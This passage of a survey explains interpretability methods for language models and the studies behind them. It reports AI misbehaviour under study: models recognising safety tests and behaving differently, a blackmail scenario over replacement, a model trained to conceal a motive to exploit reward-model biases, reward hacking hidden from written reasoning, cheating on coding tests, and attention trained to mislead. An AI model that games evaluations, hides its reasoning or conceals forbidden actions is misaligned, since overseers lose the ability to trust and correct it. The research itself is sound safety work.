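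To test this, the team suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself by setting the activations to a negative multiple of their original values. They had fixed the labels and groupings beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

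The researchers then replaced the middle step, "Texas", with "California". They identified a group of "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

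If Haiku had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The swap is therefore good evidence for an intermediate step. The evidence from the other features is weaker. In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues held everything before a chosen layer at the values the graph implies, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They also usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

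More surprisingly, the same method showed that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that contains it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed these features at the line break and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. The team found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

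Arithmetic gave Ameisen and colleagues a rare chance to check their feature labels, because they could plot every feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete plot is possible for a feature about refusals. The plots exposed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, a feature labelled as "the sum ends in 5" was really detecting a 6 and a 9 to be added. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, and suppressing those for a 9 made it answer 91. Both answers have the right tens digit and the wrong final one. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98 but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

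### How closely the substitute matches

Before error terms are added, the replacement model tests how much the transcoder has captured. Ameisen and colleagues report that it gave the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. They measured this on a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, using prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens.

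| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |

The replacement model could match the original's outputs through different mechanisms, so the team measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The team also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are least reliable for long chains of effects.

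Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they estimate that they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Many of the failures occur because the method freezes the attention weights, so it can't explain why the model attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" preceded it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the letter B being copied but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the team could not trace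 the refusal to its source.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found only features that were each active on some. Larger transcoders made this worse. A general feature can also exclude the most common cases when specialised features cover them, so it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Grouping features by hand hides these problems in the published diagrams, but the groups depend on the researchers' judgement.

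### Tracing a mechanism that was already known

An independent test is to run the method on a task whose mechanism other researchers have already worked out. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 small. The task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in the model suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

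Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the tokens 59% of the time. The graph for the prompt led from the "11" to features that clearly concern larger numbers. One of the most influential features activated on late dates in lists of years, including one in Roman numerals.

The features only partly matched the earlier account. A later starting year moves the point at which the 2023 neurons begin to promote an answer. The Roman-numeral feature mostly promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another feature did depend on the input but worked only for starting years between 06 and 14. The transcoder seems to have divided a comparison that individual neurons make over a wide range into simpler pieces that each cover part of it. Goodfire also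 picked its examples by hand from the most influential features, favouring the clear ones. The replication supports using the graphs to find relevant features, but gives less reason to believe that GPT-2 itself uses these pieces.

### Worse than a linear probe

If features are the natural units of a model's computation, they should make practical tasks easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on detecting harmful requests in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and the final test used jailbreaks absent from the training data.

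Probes restricted to a few readable features did worse on new jailbreaks than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and needed less compute. The researchers had expected the opposite. An ordinary probe can use every entry of the hidden state, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and they reasoned that a probe limited to a few features would have less opportunity to do so. Because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

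*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the DeepMind work, tested whether features help probes under difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage. Autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that reconstruction error, which researchers try to lower with new designs, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

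These results remove one of the main practical arguments for the technique, and they show how easily a method can look impressive when nobody has compared it with a simple alternative. They don't show that the features are false, because a detector trained on labelled examples can use any information in the hidden state that separates them, including some that the autoencoder has discarded.

### Features with random parts

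Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the standard scores distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random parts. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

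When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per example, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

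A real language model comes with no list of true features. For their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and built three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, and only the rule for activating them learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which texts activate a feature are random. The threshold and the feature's direction still learn.
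- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

If the scores measured learned structure, full training should win easily.

| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well written descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
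| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are too close for any of these measures to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The second row is a particular problem for the field because most people take a convincing feature label as proof of success.

One of the three "random" versions, the soft-frozen decoder, can still learn a good deal, though. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given target. The other two versions each train one half of the autoencoder, which may compensate for the random half. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the scores, but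 weaker evidence against the features. TopK's success on the simpler artificial data also shows that some designs can recover true features under suitable conditions.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders, not the transcoders behind the Haiku graphs, but the last row of the table still affects how to read the Sacramento experiment. If partly random features allow edits as precise as trained ones, a successful swap doesn't prove that the "Texas" features are the units Haiku computes with. It does show that Haiku's answer depends on an internal state that distinguishes Texas from California, even if the features are only a convenient way of changing that state.

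### Whether the neurons were unreadable after all

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputes the example that introduced the idea of superposition. He helped describe this image-model circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. He attributes much of the apparent muddle in that model to faults in its architecture and to weak tools.

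Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started judged about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. He also says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one ignores and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which he counts as one job with offshoots.

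A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In the same post, testingthewaters asks how much this helps with the research's original purpose of explaining and anticipating bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that matter most.

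Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found the features better on every measure. But they used automated scores to judge interpretability, and Korznikov and colleagues have since shown that a high score of that kind can mean little. If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace predictions through a model's own neurons, with no reconstruction error.

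### Two laboratories change their aims

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete test tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the team could not say how much it had helped to lower the error when the remaining error was still substantial.

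Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the hidden states that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing one pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not improve on it.

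Nanda and colleagues still see a use for autoencoders when researchers don't know what to look for. The technique has helped researchers find implicit planning, a hidden goal, and internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person. For a definite question, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset and first trying prompts, probes and other simple methods. They call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't ask everyone to stop pursuing it. A critic objects in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that a field run this way will keep methods that beat benchmarks rather than those that produce understanding.

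Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, the programme behind the Haiku study. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

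One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations and catch misaligned behaviour that the text doesn't reveal. Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find the causes, and Lindsey writes that their conclusions often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

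The team still works on features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. The June edition introduced a new type of sparse autoencoder.

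## Putting a model's internal states into words

Sparse features need labels before anyone can interpret them. Other diagnostic tools turn a hidden state directly into words. The earliest of these, the logit lens of 2020, needs no training.

### Reading a state through the output layer

The logit lens applies the output layer's matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to the hidden state h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

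logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer. The result is a ranked list of tokens. In GPT-2 the lists from the first layers are often nonsense, later ones contain words of roughly the right kind, and the top word usually settles on the model's final prediction some way before the last layer.

The logit lens works only if directions mean much the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that representations drift from layer to layer even in models where it seems to work.

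The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the drift. It measures how a small change in h_ℓ at position t changes the final hidden state at that position and every later one, t′, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t,

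Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and W_U has rows (1, 0) for "carrot" and (0, 1) for "rabbit". The logit lens decodes the state (1, 0) as "carrot". But if the later layers, on average, move the first entry into the second position, J_ℓ maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the Jacobian lens decodes the same state as "rabbit".

The average includes later positions, so the lens also picks up words the model is disposed to produce at some point, not just next. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

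The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Its improved J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. Even a clean readout is only a list of words, so if "reward" and "bias" top the list, a reader still can't tell whose reward it is or what is biased.

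### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get whole paragraphs instead. Their tool, built at Anthropic, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimises the average of

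‖h − ĥ‖².

The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. Both copies train on these guesses, paired with the real activations. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
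2. The verbalizer describes a batch of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this job, because the error can't pass back through a discrete choice of words.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary gradient step on the same batch, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

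The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even legible. If the verbalizer always writes "James" where the original has "Mike", and the reconstructor learns to treat "James" as "Mike", the reconstruction succeeds even though the description is wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a text can hold enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly. *Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* reports a similar problem in practice. About 90% of the specific details in one autoencoder's descriptions were false, yet those details carried most of the information the reconstructor used.

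Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the paragraphs had carried a code that relied on exact wording, the FVE should have fallen much further. The "James" code would survive, however, because a French translation keeps the wrong name. The warm start seems to help keep the text legible, since some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

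To measure how often the descriptions were true, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 split them into claims about the input text and check each one. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, it found that 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, but only 28% of those naming a person or thing and 24% of those giving a detail. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust single statements. They could check only claims about the input, because there is no text against which to check claims about the model's reasoning.

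An outside experiment gives strong evidence that a description can support good reconstruction without being true. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false.

| | Usual start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
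| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

One reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the experiment used a fifth of the usual training documents. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were far more accurate, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

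Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, except that the tool became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

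### Testing what the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which they knew what the activation should contain. Scores improved with training for all three models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86%. A language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the results compare stages of training but don't show that the tool is needed.

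Bazzani and Mossing looked for information in Qwen3-8B that the model could not put into an answer. They asked it to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language, phrasing each question 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, which is good evidence that such information exists. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator with access to a stronger model might use that instead. Longer training also made some scores worse. For example, descriptions of the method behind a mathematical answer became less informative while reconstruction kept improving.

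### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

The main use of these descriptions so far is auditing models before release. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

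To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check whether any of their descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that at least one did in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use of claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude's responses never expressed suspicion of a test.

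Nobody can directly observe whether Claude thought a scenario was a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether it did. Adding a "this is a test" direction to the hidden states raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. The measure therefore changes in the expected direction, but the 26% is not calibrated, and the rule that one token in 50 is enough to count a transcript is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly expressed suspicion. The sample tended to miss the short passage where Claude did so, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such passages didn't mention the suspicion.

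Two other findings from the audit had firmer support. The first was that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected training examples in which only the prompt had been translated into English, and they found such examples. In the second finding, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

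The team also tested descriptions by editing them. They took Opus 4.6's activation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", changed the rabbit words in its description to mouse words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Such an edit might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so the team ran a second experiment in which the edit did not name the output. The system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random edit did. However, the behaviour was brittle and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

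### Finding a planted motive

The auditing benchmark uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For instance, it would put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models give recipes with chocolate higher scores. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover the motive behind this behavior.

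Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's descriptions helped agents connect a habit to reward models but did not help them find significantly more habits. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they usually found the fake study almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

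In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark studied models with a simpler secret, a word they had been trained to conceal. The researchers compared these models' activations with those of the original models, and recovered the word from the difference in most cases.

### Asking the model instead

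Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking Claude whether it thought it was in a test, though asking would take far fewer resources. Claude can reread the whole conversation and notice clues that played no part in its earlier response, and it may not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to reason from, but it is also a language model and could still infer things the activation doesn't contain.

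Models may also have little access to their own states. Lindsey found that a model can sometimes name a concept that researchers have injected into its activations, but *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no such ability in the Llama model.

Most recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which does not by itself make them self-interpretable. The words are part of the computation, since the model reads them back as it goes, and changing them can change the answer. But attention also connects the answer to the hidden states at every earlier position, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without passing through the written words. This means that coverage, in the terms of Madsen and colleagues, is not guaranteed. A written step also may not influence the answer through its ordinary meaning.

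In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, such as using information obtained without authorisation, the figures were 20% and 29%.

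Reading activations hasn't solved this problem either. Bazzani and Mossing asked a judge to decide from an autoencoder's description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither training beyond the early stage nor their improvements to the method raised the judge's score. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based tools, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

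Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the scoring also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

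Written reasoning is still valuable for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, detected o3-mini's cheating on coding tasks far better when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only its actions and outputs. The reasoning can leave out many influences on the model's behaviour and still be useful to a monitor, as long as it reveals enough of the cheating, such as a plan to fake a test result, for someone to investigate. A transcript with no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

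## Attention weights as a built-in explanation

Attention weights differ from probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders, which are all additions to a trained model, because the model itself computes them for every text. Shading the words of a review by their weights produces a picture that looks like an explanation, and by 2019 many papers were presenting such pictures as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* and rejected it, starting a dispute that still continues.

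### A large weight on a small vector

An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector kₜ for each position t, turns the results into weights αₜ, and uses them to blend the value vectors vₜ:

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d), o = Σₜ αₜvₜ,

where d is the number of entries in q. Keys and values are separate learned transformations of the hidden states, so a position can have a large weight and a tiny value vector. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores the blend o with a list of weights θ. The logit is then Σₜ αₜ(θ·vₜ), and each position's share of it can be read off exactly:

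| Word | Attention weight | θ·v | Contribution to the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| film | 0.60 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| not | 0.20 | −4.0 | −0.80 |
| good | 0.10 | +1.0 | +0.10 |

A picture of the attention weights would highlight "film", which hardly affects the score. "Not" has a third of the weight of "film" but more than ten times the effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αₜvₜ‖, instead of the weight alone.

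That correction accounts for small vectors but not for mixing between tokens. Earlier layers may already have moved information about "not" into the hidden state at "film", so the contribution in that row may not come from the word "film" alone.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace mostly studied models with one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can draw on the whole text. For comparison, they trained models that process each word separately before attention averages the results. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news topics, drug side effects in tweets, diagnoses in hospital records, question answering and natural language inference.

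"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explained a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The paper uses Kendall's τ to compare the weights with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting each word. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

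| Texts | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and deletion | Separate words: attention and gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie-review sentences, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long movie reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts (against hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

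Attention agrees much better with gradients and deletion when each position holds only its own word, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of information between words causes much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace admit that gradients are not a ground truth, and that Kendall's τ counts every unimportant word, so the rankings might still agree about the few words that matter. But on nearly all the datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, and unimportant words should have lowered that agreement too.

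Jain and Wallace also expected that different weights would lead to different predictions. For one negative review, the trained model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

To do this systematically, they froze the hidden states and searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum. Records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis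 and moving attention away from them changes the output.

If the LSTM has already encoded the label "negative" at every position, so that θ·v is about −4 everywhere, any attention weights that sum to one give a logit of about −4.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A long movie review has 179 tokens on average, and the search for alternative weights could freely adjust all 179 weights to reach a single number, separately for each review. No trained model had produced those weights. In a real model, the attention layer is trained together with the other layers, so replacing its output by hand breaks the link that made the weights seem informative.

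They began by checking whether the models needed attention at all, and trained versions in which every position always gets the same weight. They then trained adversaries, complete models that learn to match the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's. For each text, training minimises

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention),

where λ sets how hard the adversary tries to be different. The table gives F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The adversaries are the most accurate ones whose attention differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average.

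| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's distance in attention (at most 0.69) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Movie-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Long movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

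On the two news datasets, equal weights do almost as well as learned ones, so it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights doesn't change the model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets. On the other four, their adversarial models support Jain and Wallace's main point, because a whole model can reach the same accuracy with quite different attention. But this is harder than the earlier search suggested, since adversarial models that had to work on every text at once changed predictions more for the same difference in attention.

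Attention weights vary somewhat between training runs even when no one is deliberately trying to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original model from eight random starts. Its attention was surprisingly stable on movie-review sentences, but on records of patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's divergent weights look less remarkable.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the weights carry information about words. They took each text's attention weights from a trained model and froze them. They then trained a simple network that sees one word at a time on the task, using the frozen weights to average its outputs.

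| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie-review sentences | Long movie reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary training does put attention on useful words. It performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights on both sets of movie reviews, even though the adversary for the long reviews had an F1 of 0.905. Presumably the adversary attended to positions where the LSTM had stored information from elsewhere, which doesn't help a network that sees only the word at each position. The test therefore shows that the LSTM's weights mark words useful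 for the task, but not whether the LSTM used those words in proportion to their weights.

### Training attention to hide what matters

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked what a dishonest developer could do. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − A),

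where A is the total attention on forbidden words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 when A is 0.99 and 0.01 when A is 0.01.

In the clearest experiment, the models had to identify the gender of a person in a biography, and the pronouns alone determined the correct label.

| Model | Attention on pronouns, before and after the penalty | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without pronouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
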